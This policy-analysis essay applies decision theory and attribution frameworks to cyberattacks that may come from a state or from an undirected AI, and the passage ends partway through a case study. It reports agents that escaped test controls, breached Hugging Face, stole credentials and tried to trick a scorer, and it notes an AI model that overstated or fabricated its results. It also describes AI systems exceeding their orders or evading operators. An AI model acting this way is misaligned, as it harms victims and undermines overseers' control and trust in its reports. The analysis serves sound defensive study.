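# Choosing a crisis response when the attacker may be a state or an autonomous AI

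## The decision when nobody knows who attacked

When a large cyberattack hits a country, its government has to decide what to do while it is still working out who did it. Attribution, the work of judging who carried out an attack, who deployed the means and who gave the order, tends to be slow because attackers route their traffic through other people's machines and use one another's tools. Capable AI systems have added to the possible suspects. An attack may be state-directed, meaning that a government ordered it, whether people or AI systems carried it out. It may also be an undirected AI attack, which an AI system makes without orders from any person or government.

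A response that works against one kind of attacker can make it harder to deal with the other. Threats and reprisals may stop a hostile government, but they have no effect on a runaway program, and they alienate a country whose help the victim may badly need to track that program through the world's networks. A government that doesn't know who attacked has to look for responses that work tolerably well whoever is responsible, judge how valuable better attribution would be, and decide how long it can safely wait.

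### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

In 2025, RAND, an American policy research organisation, rehearsed this decision with officials and analysts in an exercise called Robot Insurgency. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, October 2025) describes four runs held over two months from that spring. The exercise belongs to a series about crises on the way to artificial general intelligence, which many people take to mean AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. Girven, introducing the series for RAND, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours, and wrote that the series is meant to help people prepare and does not claim to predict anything.

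In each two-hour run, the players acted as the US Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group within the National Security Council that sends recommendations to the President. A facilitator played the National Security Advisor. The participant table lists 50 people, of whom 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The mix varied widely between runs. All eleven players in the fourth run came from government, while the third run had one government staff member and eleven analysts.

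RAND asked the players to imagine a world much like their own, twelve to eighteen months in the future. An attack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power control systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country. Intelligence reports described similar attacks around the world. The players had to advise the President without being told who was responsible. In the second turn, set one week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents (programs that pursue tasks by themselves over many steps) had carried out the attack. The agents were now spreading through networks worldwide and taking over factories. They did not communicate, and nobody knew why they were doing this.

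Every group spent the first turn arguing about the most likely culprit, because their advice depended on the answer. If China had launched the attack, the players thought, it was an act of war and called for an assertive response to forestall Chinese moves in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, the United States would want a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI agent had done it, the United States would need China's help at once to lock down networks and stop the agent from spreading. The players regarded these courses as mutually exclusive. A government can hardly mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking it for deep cooperation.

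Smith and colleagues present all of these responses as mutually incompatible, which seems a little too strong. By their own description, the coalition against terrorists and the joint effort against a rogue AI would both include China. The sharp conflict is between confronting China and pursuing either of the other responses, and it concerns relations with China more than technical measures.

Because the players did not know who had attacked, they looked for actions that would make sense whoever it was, and called these "no-regret" responses. That name needs more scrutiny than they had time to give it. They suggested hardening the defences of critical infrastructure and military command systems, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. Such measures amount to containment, which means hardening and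 isolating one's own systems without accusing or striking anyone. But players in all four runs worried about further attacks in the coming days, and said this would push them towards more aggressive and disruptive action.

### How much the exercise can support

RAND ran only four sessions and did not vary the conditions between them. Every group began without an attribution and then learned that AI agents were to blame. No group learned in the second turn that China was responsible, so none had to look back on a week of sharing its defensive plans with the attacker. RAND also did not run a group that knew the culprit from the start, so nobody can tell from these sessions how much of the players' trouble came from the missing attribution and how much from the size of the attack.

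The organisers also shaped what the players talked about. They made small changes to the scenario and the courses of action between runs. They chose to "lean into" loss of control over AI, reasoning that the possible harm is very large even though nobody knows what form it would take. They also put the question of whom to blame on the list of things for players to decide, so it is unsurprising that players found it central. The notetakers recorded opinions, and nobody observed whether working with China would have stopped the agents or whether isolating data centres would have saved any power stations.

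Measuring how uncertainty affects behaviour would take something closer to *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, in which Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer used a quasi-experimental wargame with 580 players to test rival hypotheses about technology, uncertainty and nuclear escalation. RAND may move some way in that direction. Smith and colleagues say that players in later runs might be able to attribute the attack quickly, and comparing a set of such runs with the original four would give at least a rough contrast. The U.S. Naval War College's *Navy Private Sector Critical Infrastructure War Game Report* (2017) describes a game with no uncertainty about the attacker. Its designers told players who was behind every attack, giving up some realism to study other matters.

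Some support comes from exercises with different designers and plots. *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War* (Harding, Dickson and Pusztaszeri, 2025) describes a set of cyberattack wargames that tested American policymakers for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. It found that doubt about the attacker's identity severely hampered rapid responses, and that players were slower the less sure they were that a government was behind the attack. One player wanted "to impose costs but not escalate", but did not know on whom to impose them. Another described having to stall for time and act forcefully at the same time. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes how senior officials from Germany, the Netherlands and France handled a simulated crisis in which criminals exploited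 a government-backed AI model. The culprits were criminals from the outset, but participants had no agreed thresholds and still spent time debating what they were facing when they might have been responding to it, so naming the attacker would not by itself have ended the hesitation.

Lawson (2026), in *The Day After 2*, makes the more basic objection that a frightening scenario should not be treated as evidence that the threat is real. He is responding to a set of exercises that AI companies run, and he accepts that planning for bad futures is useful. RAND, which developed the "day after" method in the early 1990s, imagined Iran launching devastating cyberattacks on its neighbours and the United States in a 1996 study. Lawson observes that in the actual war with Iran, cyberattacks have so far been the least effective of Iran's responses. His objection is sound, so Robot Insurgency can't be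 used to judge how likely such an attack is.

Evidence that undirected AI attacks happen has to come from elsewhere, and some has emerged since July 2026. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that an autonomous AI agent system carried out an entire intrusion into the production infrastructure of the company, which hosts AI models and datasets, and reached some internal datasets and credentials. According to the timeline in Willison (2026), Hugging Face did not yet know on 16 July which model was involved, and OpenAI said on 21 July that the agents were its own. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents had got past controls meant to keep them off the internet during internal tests. The incident was far smaller than RAND's fictional one, and OpenAI came forward five days after the disclosure. A government with 26 dead and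 a hostile power under suspicion could not count on the agents' owner doing the same.

So the exercise is weak evidence about how real principals would behave and no evidence about which response works. But the conflict it brought out does not depend much on the number of players, because a government cannot confront a country and work closely with it on the same emergency. The players lacked a way to weigh the possibilities against one another, and decision theory, the study of how to choose, has a simple one.

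### Actions, hypotheses and losses

Thoma's *Decision Theory* lays out a choice as a table. Each row is an action the chooser can take. Each column is what decision theorists call a state of the world, a condition that matters for the choice but that the chooser does not control. Because "state" can also mean a country, "hypothesis" is clearer here. An attribution hypothesis is one candidate explanation of who or what is behind an attack. The truth about last week's attack is already fixed when the government chooses, even if little is known about it. The columns should not overlap, and together they should cover every case.

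Where a row meets a column there is an outcome, and the table needs a number for how bad that outcome is. This number is the loss. Thoma works with utilities, which measure how good an outcome is, but a loss is just a utility with its sign reversed, and the advice comes out the same. The probability of a hypothesis is a number between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be true, and over a full set of columns the probabilities add up to 1. To get the expected loss of an action, multiply its loss under each hypothesis by the probability of that hypothesis and add up the results. For two hypotheses, H₁ and H₂, and an action A:

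expected loss of A = p(H₁) × loss(A, H₁) + p(H₂) × loss(A, H₂)

The usual rule is to choose the action with the lowest expected loss. Decision theorists have proposed other rules, some of which don't require probabilities.

It is harder to say where the probabilities come from. Thoma notes that some theorists reserve the word "risk" for cases where the objective probabilities are known, as they are for a roulette wheel. They speak of "uncertainty" where the chooser can only make her own judgement, of "ambiguity" where she can assign probabilities to some possibilities but not others, and of "ignorance" where she can assign none. Vague probabilities fall in between and are common in intelligence work. An analyst may say that the probability that a foreign government is behind an attack is between 40 and 60 percent, and refuse to be more exact. After a cyberattack, nobody knows the objective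 probabilities. A government will have judgements, probably vague ones, and in the first hours it may have no basis for any number.

### A small example

Suppose a government has suffered a serious cyberattack. It suspects one foreign state, but also thinks an AI system may have acted without orders. It can retaliate against the suspected state, cooperate with that state against a possible rogue AI, contain the damage on its own systems, or do nothing. Losses in the table below range from 0 (no further harm) to 100 (the worst outcome shown). These numbers are made up to illustrate the reasoning and don't come from any exercise or incident.

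| Action | Loss if state-directed | Loss if undirected AI | Expected loss at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retaliate | 20 | 100 | 60 |
| Cooperate with the suspected state | 80 | 10 | 45 |
| Contain | 40 | 35 | 37.5 |
| Do nothing | 90 | 95 | 92.5 |

Retaliation against a guilty state has a loss of 20. It hits the right party and gives it a reason to stop, but it could still cause escalation. If an AI system acted without orders, the same strike has a loss of 100, because the government has attacked an innocent country, may have started a war, and has lost its most useful partner without stopping the AI.

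Cooperation, unlike a strike, does less harm if the other state is innocent. The loss is then only 10, because the two countries can close off networks together and little further damage gets through. If the state is guilty, the loss is 80, because the government is showing its defences to the attacker and giving it time to prepare the next attack. This is still less than the 100 for striking an innocent country, on the assumption that a needless war is worse than a betrayed trust. A reader who fears a second, larger attack more than a war could reasonably reverse the two figures.

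Containment has a loss of 40 if a state is responsible, because it blunts the state's next attacks but doesn't punish the first, and the state may try again. The loss is 35 if the attacker is an undirected AI, because isolated systems are harder to infect but the AI stays at large in other countries' networks. Both figures include the harm from switching off systems that people rely on. Doing nothing has a loss of 90 if a state is responsible and 95 if an AI is. The small difference reflects a guess that a government might stop once it had what it wanted, while a runaway AI has no obvious stopping point.

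If each hypothesis has probability 0.5, the expected loss of retaliating is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 100 = 60. For cooperating it is 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 10 = 45, for containing 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 35 = 37.5, and for doing nothing 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 95 = 92.5. Containment has the lowest expected loss, although it is not the best action under either hypothesis. Its loss is moderate under both, whereas retaliation and cooperation each have a low loss under one hypothesis and a very high loss under the other.

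Analysts can still choose a response when they have only a rough probability. If they put the chance of a state-directed attack between 40 and 60 percent, containment has the lowest expected loss across the whole range, though at 40 percent it is only slightly better than cooperation (37 against 38). If they widen the range to start at 30 percent, no single response is best throughout, because at 30 percent cooperation has an expected loss of 31 and containment 36.5.

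Even odds are less neutral than they look when there is no basis for any probability. Suppose an official splits the undirected AI attack into two cases, an AI that escaped from a developer's tests and one that went astray in ordinary commercial use, with the same losses in both. Each of the three possibilities now gets a probability of one third, so the probability of a state-directed attack drops from a half to a third. The expected loss falls to 33.3 for cooperating but only to 36.7 for containing, and the recommendation changes from containment to cooperation even though nobody has learned anything about the attack. *Decisions under Ignorance* (2023) makes the general objection that if a rule gives every possibility an equal probability, its recommendation can depend on whether someone has split a possibility into two duplicates, which should make no difference.

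The choice depends on the sizes of the losses as well as their order. If the losses for containment were 50 and 45 instead of 40 and 35, it would still be the second-best action under each hypothesis, but its expected loss at even odds would be 47.5, which is worse than cooperation's 45. A government would therefore want to know how well containment works before relying on the table. In all four runs, RAND's players questioned whether the United States could carry out a wide shutdown of vulnerable systems. Many also thought that an effective response of any kind might be nearly impossible against an AI agent as widespread as the one in the scenario. If they were right, the 35 for containment is too low, and the 10 for cooperation may be too low as well.

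A table with four rows and two columns drastically simplifies the decision. The decision theorist Leonard Savage called a problem that includes everything relevant to the choice a "grand world" problem. In practice, people use simplified "small world" versions. Thoma reports a test for these from the philosopher James Joyce: it is rational to use the small version to the extent that one has good reason to think the full one would give the same answer. This table probably does not pass. It has no column for terrorists, whom RAND's players took seriously, or for criminals. If a criminal gang made the attack, retaliating against a foreign government would be as misplaced as it is when the attacker is an undirected AI, and the best response might be arrests, for which the table has no row.

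## Why "a state or an AI" is more than two possibilities

Adding columns for terrorists and criminals would make the table more complete, but "a state" and "an AI" would still not be mutually exclusive, because "AI" describes what carried out an attack and "state" describes who wanted it. In 2025, hackers whom the AI company Anthropic linked to the Chinese government had an AI system do most of their work. Asking who did it therefore means asking which system acted, who deployed it, and who ordered the act.

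### Three levels of attribution

Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, distinguish three levels of attribution and tie each to a legal test. Technical attribution concerns the system and requires several independent forensic traces that point to the same state. Tracing an attack to a government's computers usually proves little on its own, since somebody else may have broken into them. Operational attribution concerns deployment and requires a documented record of the unit or commander who set the system up and switched it on. Command attribution concerns the commander who authorised its use. It requires that the commander knew, or should have known, what kind of acts the system would carry out, and failed to take reasonable steps against unlawful ones.

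A finding at one level does not entail a finding at another, as three cases from Malik and colleagues show. NotPetya, a malicious program released in 2017, did an estimated $10 billion of damage in 65 countries. Malik and colleagues consider the technical level settled by the United States' indictment of six Russian military intelligence officers in October 2020, but no public record shows who authorised the program to spread by itself outside Ukraine. Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iranian nuclear equipment and came to light in 2010, left strong technical evidence, yet nobody has published the name of the unit or commander who deployed it. In the Volt Typhoon case, the US cybersecurity agency blamed China for intruders hidden inside American infrastructure, although the technical evidence was weak and the chain of command remains unknown. These verdicts rest on public records, and intelligence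 agencies may know more.

The tests suit a tribunal better than a cabinet in the first week of a crisis. A victim is unlikely to obtain another state's deployment records. The technical test also assumes that a state controls the system, so it doesn't cover a company's runaway model. The command test covers both a commander who wanted the attack and one who should have foreseen it, although a victim may want to treat the two very differently. To choose a response, a government can ask the same three questions but answer them with probabilities instead of legal verdicts.

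The answers can easily differ. Companies sell access to their AI systems to customers in many countries. A hijacker could turn one government's AI against another country, so that the system and its deployment trace to one government and the order to another. An AI that a state sends to spy may also sabotage something without orders.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. The attackers used Anthropic's model Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them. Anthropic spent the ten days after detection working out the extent of the operation, banning accounts and notifying targets as it went. It published its findings in November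 and attributed the campaign with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. In one sequence, it worked for one to four hours, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving. But people chose the targets, approved the move from scouting to attack, and decided which data to take. They made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign, according to Anthropic's public announcement. Because the 80 to 90 percent figure measures only labour, a state could still direct an attack in which AI did 99 percent of the work.

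A victim who had identified only the AI system would have traced the attack to Anthropic, an American company. Anthropic could trace it further because the attackers were using its service, where it could see their activity and cut off their access. If they had downloaded a model and run it themselves, no company would have been monitoring their use of it.

The claim that a government ordered the attack is the weakest part of the attribution. Anthropic's report covers the AI's work in detail but does not explain how the company connected the group to the Chinese government. "State-sponsored" can also describe several arrangements. According to Just Security's *The Era of AI-Orchestrated Hacking Has Begun*, many state-affiliated groups in China work like businesses, breaking into organisations on a large scale and selling what they steal to government and commercial customers. The campaign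 fits that model well. Such a group could attack 30 targets in the hope of finding a buyer, without orders from any official.

Under international law, a state's responsibility for an attack depends largely on its relationship to the attackers. Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, explain that a state is responsible for the conduct of its own organs, whether a person or a machine carried out the act. If the attackers are outside the state, the victim has to show that the state had "effective control" over them. In 1986, the International Court of Justice held that even financing and equipping a group and selecting its targets was not enough to meet this test.

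Some outside researchers doubted how effective the campaign was, and Anthropic found that Claude often overstated its results and sometimes made them up. Neither point counts against the attribution. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, a policy memo by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien written after July 2026, still describes the campaign as Chinese and state-sponsored, though it adds no new evidence. China is not the only state linked to such operations. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes an actor who automated operations against Ukrainian and European government targets, and whose methods and choice of targets are consistent with Russian state espionage.

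### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 the three questions had different answers. The agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems were OpenAI's, OpenAI had deployed them in an internal test, and nobody had ordered the attack. Neither company worked this out until a week after the intrusion ended. The dates below come from Hugging Face's disclosure and the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August.

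| Date (July 2026) | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 | Agents break into its production systems | Does not know that its agents are doing this |
| 16 | Announces an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent system; does not know which model or whose | Learns of the intrusion from the announcement |
| 17 | Still does not know | Contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data |
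| 19 | Still does not know | Receives an alert about one of its tests and sees no link to Hugging Face |
| 20 | Compares evidence with OpenAI and finds matches | Finds Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files, and tells Hugging Face that its models were probably involved |
| 21 | Its chief executive says he sees no malicious intent | Announces publicly that its models were responsible |

By 16 July, before it knew who the attacker was, Hugging Face had closed the weaknesses, removed the intruder, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It also brought in outside forensic specialists, advised its users to replace their access tokens, and had AI agents analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, when such work usually takes days. None of these steps depended on the attacker's identity.

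Hugging Face had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement, which came closer to a judgement about the culprit. When OpenAI came forward, The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* said it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint. A company can do that fairly easily, but a government cannot undo a reprisal it has already launched.

During its investigation, Hugging Face found a clue to the culprit, the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI's report does not say when Hugging Face noticed it. The name alone could not have identified the culprit, because an outsider might have hacked OpenAI or planted the name. The evidence became much stronger on 20 July, when OpenAI reported the credentials it had found and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its response.

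OpenAI knew little more than its victim, Hugging Face. If Hugging Face had asked on 17 July whether OpenAI was responsible, OpenAI would presumably have said no and believed it. Yet it had missed several warnings. In late May, an internal team had seen agents accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about a test, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. A government that asks a foreign counterpart whether it was responsible for an attack could likewise get an honest but wrong answer.

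SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advised readers to treat OpenAI's first account as marketing until somebody corroborated it, since a story about an escaped model also advertises how capable the model is. That was reasonable in July, but much corroboration has followed. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, studied about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work and reasoning and found that 700 agents had taken part. OpenAI commissioned the study, supplied the transcripts and limited it to 7 to 13 July, so the researchers were not fully independent.

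According to early accounts, the agents attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. METR and Redwood later found that the agents could already produce the answers and mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the incident mainly as a security issue. It now traces the intrusion to models that resorted to unintended strategies when their tasks were hard.

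No later account has found a person who ordered the attack, but an outsider would have struggled to rule one out. From what Hugging Face could see, the intrusion could have been an OpenAI operation or the work of a rogue employee or somebody who had taken over the agents. The best evidence against these explanations was the record of the agents' reasoning, which only OpenAI had. If a state's AI made an attack like this, the victim would depend on that state for the same kind of evidence.

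### Six hypotheses

Together the three questions yield a longer list of attribution hypotheses than "a state or an AI".

| Hypothesis | Whose system | Who deployed it | Who ordered this attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state uses AI as a tool | Anyone's | The state or its contractors | The state |
| A state's AI exceeds its orders | Usually the state's | The state | Nobody |
| A company's AI escapes a test | The company's | The company | Nobody |
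| Criminals use AI | Anyone's | The criminals | The criminals |
| An AI has no remaining operator | Anyone's | Someone who has lost control of it | Nobody |
| Somebody imitates a state | Anyone's | Someone other than the suspected state | The imitator |

If a state's AI exceeds its orders and launches an attack, that is an undirected AI attack, because no person or government ordered it, even though a state deployed the AI. Criminals used to be easier to rule out because an attack took great skill. Riley's *Anthropic says AI now lets lone operators run state-level hacking campaigns* (2026) suggests that this is changing.

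Imitation overlaps with other rows because the imitator may be a criminal gang or a rival state. An AI might also plant false evidence without anyone ordering it to. To avoid this overlap, analysts can file an attack under imitation whenever it includes evidence planted to implicate the suspected state, and use the other rows only for attacks without such evidence.

An AI with no remaining operator is the least familiar case. Specialists use the term "highly autonomous cyber-capable agents" for AI systems that could run a complete hacking campaign for weeks or months without human supervision. To qualify, a system must be able to do at least what ten experienced hackers could do in several months with up to a million dollars. Such an agent is a tool while somebody controls it, but becomes a threat actor if its operators permanently lose control. That could happen if the agent pursues a goal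 they didn't intend, an adversary hijacks it, or many agents interact in ways nobody planned. To survive without an operator, the agent would have to find its own computing power and money and avoid being switched off. OpenAI's agents had broken out of their test environment, but OpenAI could still end the tests and shut the models down.

An attack can move from one row to another. A state may launch an agent as a tool and lose control of it a week later, making a correct attribution out of date while the attack is still going on. States also have a reason to give an agent more control than they otherwise would, because human operators who run an attack's infrastructure leave traces that investigators can follow. An attack that a government ordered may therefore look very much like one that nobody ordered.

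### How finely to divide

The list of hypotheses could be extended almost indefinitely to cover every company and every gang. But a government needs to separate two hypotheses only if it would rank its available actions differently under each. Whether a state used human hackers or AI agents may matter a lot to investigators, but if the government would rank retaliating, containing, cooperating and doing nothing in the same order either way, it can treat the two as one hypothesis.

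The possibility that a state's AI exceeded its orders is a good test because it seems to belong with the state hypothesis. Here it has its own column, next to the two from the earlier example. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Action | Loss if state-directed | Loss if a state's AI exceeded its orders | Loss if other undirected AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retaliate | 20 | 90 | 100 |
| Cooperate with the suspected state | 80 | 25 | 10 |
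| Contain | 40 | 40 | 35 |
| Do nothing | 90 | 85 | 95 |

If the state has lost control of its AI, a strike will not stop the AI and may end the state's efforts to rein it in. Cooperation is valuable because the state knows the system better than anyone, but the state will want to hide part of the operation it has been running against the victim. Doing nothing is slightly less bad than it would be with another undirected AI, because the state has its own reasons to regain control.

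On these numbers, the four actions rank in the order cooperate, contain, do nothing, retaliate. This is the same order as for any other undirected AI attack and very different from the order for a state-directed one. When choosing among these four actions, the hypothesis therefore belongs in the AI column, even though a state built or obtained the system, deployed it and may well be legally responsible for the damage.

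Counting an AI that exceeded its orders as state-directed can change the decision. Suppose analysts think there is a 50 percent chance that the suspected state's system carried out the attack, and they enter all of it as state-directed. Containment then has the lowest expected loss, as in the original example. But suppose they split the same 50 percent into 30 percent for an attack that the state ordered and 20 percent for an AI that exceeded its orders. Cooperation now has an expected loss of 0.3 × 80 + 0.2 × 25 + 0.5 × 10 = 34, while containment stays at 37.5.

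Adding an action can require adding a hypothesis. Suppose the government could also privately demand that the suspected state shut its system down. The illustrative loss is 15 if the state's AI exceeded its orders and 60 if the AI is unconnected to that state. The demand would be the best action in the first case but worse than both cooperation and containment in the second, so the two hypotheses would need separate columns.

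Lawyers divide the cases for other purposes, such as assigning responsibility. Nayak and colleagues propose a treaty that would make a state responsible for what its autonomous cyber weapon does within its authorisation. The state could avoid responsibility only by showing that it had kept the weapon under adequate human control and that the harm came from an action outside the weapon's programmed limits. Nayak and colleagues scored eleven documented state operations and found that none came close to adequate control, though they call the scoring illustrative. But because the basic rule covers only acts within the authorisation, a state might argue that the rule does not apply when its AI exceeds that authorisation. Any such exemption would also give states a reason to claim falsely that their AI had escaped.

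### Missing hypotheses and the two-column table

In its statement of 16 July, Hugging Face considered whether the model behind the intrusion was a commercial one whose safeguards somebody had bypassed or an openly available one without restrictions. It was in fact a developer's own model, running in a test with its safeguards deliberately reduced, a possibility the statement did not mention. The omission probably did little harm, because the company would have made the same repairs either way, but a similar omission could do a lot of harm in a larger crisis.

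Leaving a hypothesis out of the table in effect gives it a probability of zero, which no evidence can raise. Its share of the probability goes to the remaining hypotheses, which then look more likely than they should. The omission can also lead a government to overlook a useful action. If it has left out an escaped test model, for example, it has little reason to ask all AI developers to check their running tests, though that would take little effort and might find the culprit within a day. Adding a column for "something else" reserves some probability, but a government can't work out the losses for a possibility it hasn't described.

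The government can still calculate how likely a missing hypothesis would have to be to change its choice. In the original two-column table at even odds, the expected loss from containment is 7.5 points lower than from cooperation. A third hypothesis might be an AI so widespread that isolating one's own systems hardly helps, with illustrative losses of 70 for containment and 40 for cooperation. If this hypothesis has probability q and the two original columns share the rest equally, containment remains better as long as (1 − q) × 7.5 is greater than q × 30, which means q is below 0.2. Leaving the hypothesis out therefore leads the government to choose the wrong one of these two actions only if the hypothesis is more than 20 percent likely.

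Two columns are a fair simplification if the hypotheses within each column rank the available actions in the same order and the omitted hypotheses are too unlikely to change the choice. Both conditions may hold in the first hours, when only a few crude actions are available. The table is most reliable for deciding whether to strike the suspected state. Here the second column can represent criminals and imitators as well as runaway AI, since striking a state that did not order the attack is a bad idea in all these cases. The table is less reliable for choosing partners, because the right partner might be a foreign government, a police force or an AI company.

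Responses can rank in the same order under two hypotheses even when the losses differ in size, and the difference matters as evidence comes in. Suppose investigators establish that the suspected state did deploy the system, and they put the chance that it ordered the attack at 35 percent and the chance that its AI exceeded its orders at 65 percent. With the original table's losses for undirected AI, cooperation has a lower expected loss than containment, at 34.5 against 36.75. With the losses for an AI that exceeded its orders, containment is better, at 40 against 44.25. Relying on the two-column table would therefore mean sharing defensive plans with the state that deployed the system.

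## How evidence should change belief about the attacker

A government can use Bayes' rule to work out how much new evidence should change its estimate of the probability that a state directed the attack. The rule is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability of one hypothesis divided by the probability of its rival. A probability of 50 percent means odds of 1 to 1, and 80 percent means odds of 4 to 1.

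new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. Suppose investigators find that the attackers copied only files about a disputed border, and that 40 percent of state-directed attacks would show this pattern, compared with 10 percent of undirected AI attacks. The likelihood ratio is 4, so even odds become 4 to 1, and the probability of a state-directed attack rises from 50 to 80 percent. The pattern is evidence of a state-directed attack even though most such attacks would not show it, because it is rarer still in undirected AI attacks.

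This update changes the decision under the illustrative losses in the original two-column table. Containment had the lowest expected loss at even odds, but at 80 percent, retaliation has a lower expected loss (36) than containment (39).

### Reports that share a source

Suppose the ratio of 4 comes from two reports, one by a security company and one by an intelligence agency, each with an illustrative likelihood ratio of 2. Multiplying these ratios is correct only if the reports are independent under each hypothesis, meaning that once we assume who attacked, the content of one report doesn't help to predict the other. If both rest on the same fragment of code, the agency's report adds nothing to the company's. The odds are then 2 to 1, or 67 percent, and containment is clearly better than retaliation, at 38.3 against 46.7. Counting the fragment twice would lead the government to retaliate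 instead.

Such overlaps are easy to miss. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2025), American investigators combine technical traces with outside material such as security companies' reports, think tank analysis and news stories. An agency may therefore rely partly on a company's report, and a newspaper may then seem to confirm the finding by quoting an official who has read the same report. When two reports partly overlap, the later one deserves some weight, but less than it would have alone.

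### Signs that an AI did the work

Machine speed, a huge volume of requests and long runs of failed attempts all suggest that an AI carried out an attack. They reveal little about whether anyone ordered it, because a state that uses AI leaves the same traces as an AI acting alone. Suppose, for illustration, that 90 percent of AI-run attacks show these signs and 10 percent of human-run attacks do. If states use AI for half of their attacks, the signs appear in half of all state-directed attacks. The likelihood ratio in favour of an AI acting alone is then 0.9 divided by 0.5, or 1.8, which raises a 50 percent probability to 64 percent. If states use AI for nine attacks in ten, the ratio drops to about 1.1 and the probability rises only to 52 percent.

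Nobody has the data to replace these made-up figures. Nayak and colleagues list what is missing, including a collection of past operations with verified culprits and separate timing statistics for AI-run and human-run attacks on state infrastructure. Egan and Nie (2026), in *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts With Knowing They're Happening*, write that the US government has no systematic way to tell whether an attack came from new AI capabilities or conventional methods. Better data would help distinguish the two, but it wouldn't help establish whether anyone ordered the attack.

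### Evidence that separates the hypotheses

Fit with a state's aims is more useful evidence, since an AI acting alone has no particular reason to pick the targets a given government would pick. But outsiders are poor judges of what a government wants. In May 2017, WannaCry, a self-spreading program that locked people's files and demanded a ransom, hit more than 300,000 people in some 150 countries. The security company Symantec was very confident that people associated with the Lazarus Group, hackers linked to North Korea, had made it. Yet Symantec thought the flawed code, indiscriminate spread and ransom demands did not fit the North Korean government's objectives (Fortune, 2017). Within weeks, the US National Security Agency (NSA) had linked the program to North Korea's spy agency. Fit also doesn't help to identify a state's AI that exceeded its orders, because the AI may well have kept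 to the state's usual targets.

Payment and hosting records can show who rented the servers and paid for the computing power. If they lead to a state's contractor, the state probably deployed the system, but the records would look the same whether the state ordered the attack or its AI exceeded its orders. If the attackers used stolen accounts or hijacked machines, the records lead to another victim.

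Developers' logs can provide more direct evidence of the order itself. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) explains that usually the victim sees what the agent did, while the company hosting the model sees which account was using it, and neither can match the two alone. The paper proposes that an authorised investigator place distinctive content where the agent will read it, then ask the company to search a short stretch of its logs for that content. This works only if the agent is still active, the company is honest, and the model runs on the company's machines.

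Investigators can use the logs to try to work out where each action came from. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) sorts an agent's actions into those a user directly instructed, those the agent derived from an ambiguous instruction, those it started by itself, and those nobody can classify. Even a complete record of the inputs may leave more than one explanation, because a language model can respond differently to the same input. Finding an order in the logs is stronger evidence than finding none. Tamper-evident logging can prove that nobody altered the entries but, according to *HANSARD* (2026), it can never prove that the log is complete. A state could hand over genuine logs and leave out the file containing the order.

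A developer's admission, like OpenAI's in July 2026, is strong evidence of an accident when the developer has nothing to gain from it. But a state that ordered an attack would benefit if people believed it was an accident. If developers would admit 60 percent of real accidents, and states would stage a false admission after 15 percent of the attacks they order, an admission has a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of an accident. These figures are illustrative, and the 15 percent would rise if governments treated accidents leniently. Silence in the first days proves very little, as OpenAI's case showed.

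A suspected state is less likely to be the attacker if the same attack hits it at the same time, because governments normally spare their own networks. SC Media's *NSA, British security officials* reported that WannaCry also hit Russia's interior ministry and a Chinese energy company. Neither country turned out to be behind it. But the same reasoning would have cleared Russia of NotPetya, which damaged the Russian oil company Rosneft. A program that spreads by itself can easily reach the country that released it. A government can also exaggerate its losses to look innocent, or hide them to avoid looking weak.

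### Solar Sunrise

Motive and timing are important evidence about an attacker, but they can mislead, as they did in the case investigators called Solar Sunrise. On 3 February 1998, the US Air Force's computer emergency team told the FBI that somebody was breaking into military networks. At the time, Iraq had declared several sites off-limits to UN weapons inspectors, and the United States was sending some 2,000 Marines and a third aircraft carrier to the region as it prepared for possible military action.

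The National Security Archive (2023) has reconstructed the 1998 Solar Sunrise intrusions from declassified documents. The intruders used a flaw in the Solaris 2.4 operating system to take full control of machines, and by late February the FBI knew of at least eleven compromised Defense Department systems, many at Air Force bases. None was classified, but they handled the logistics, administration and accounting that the military needed to deploy its forces. The intruders hid their origin by passing through a chain of other computers, including those of Emirnet, an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates and one of the only gateways into Iraq.

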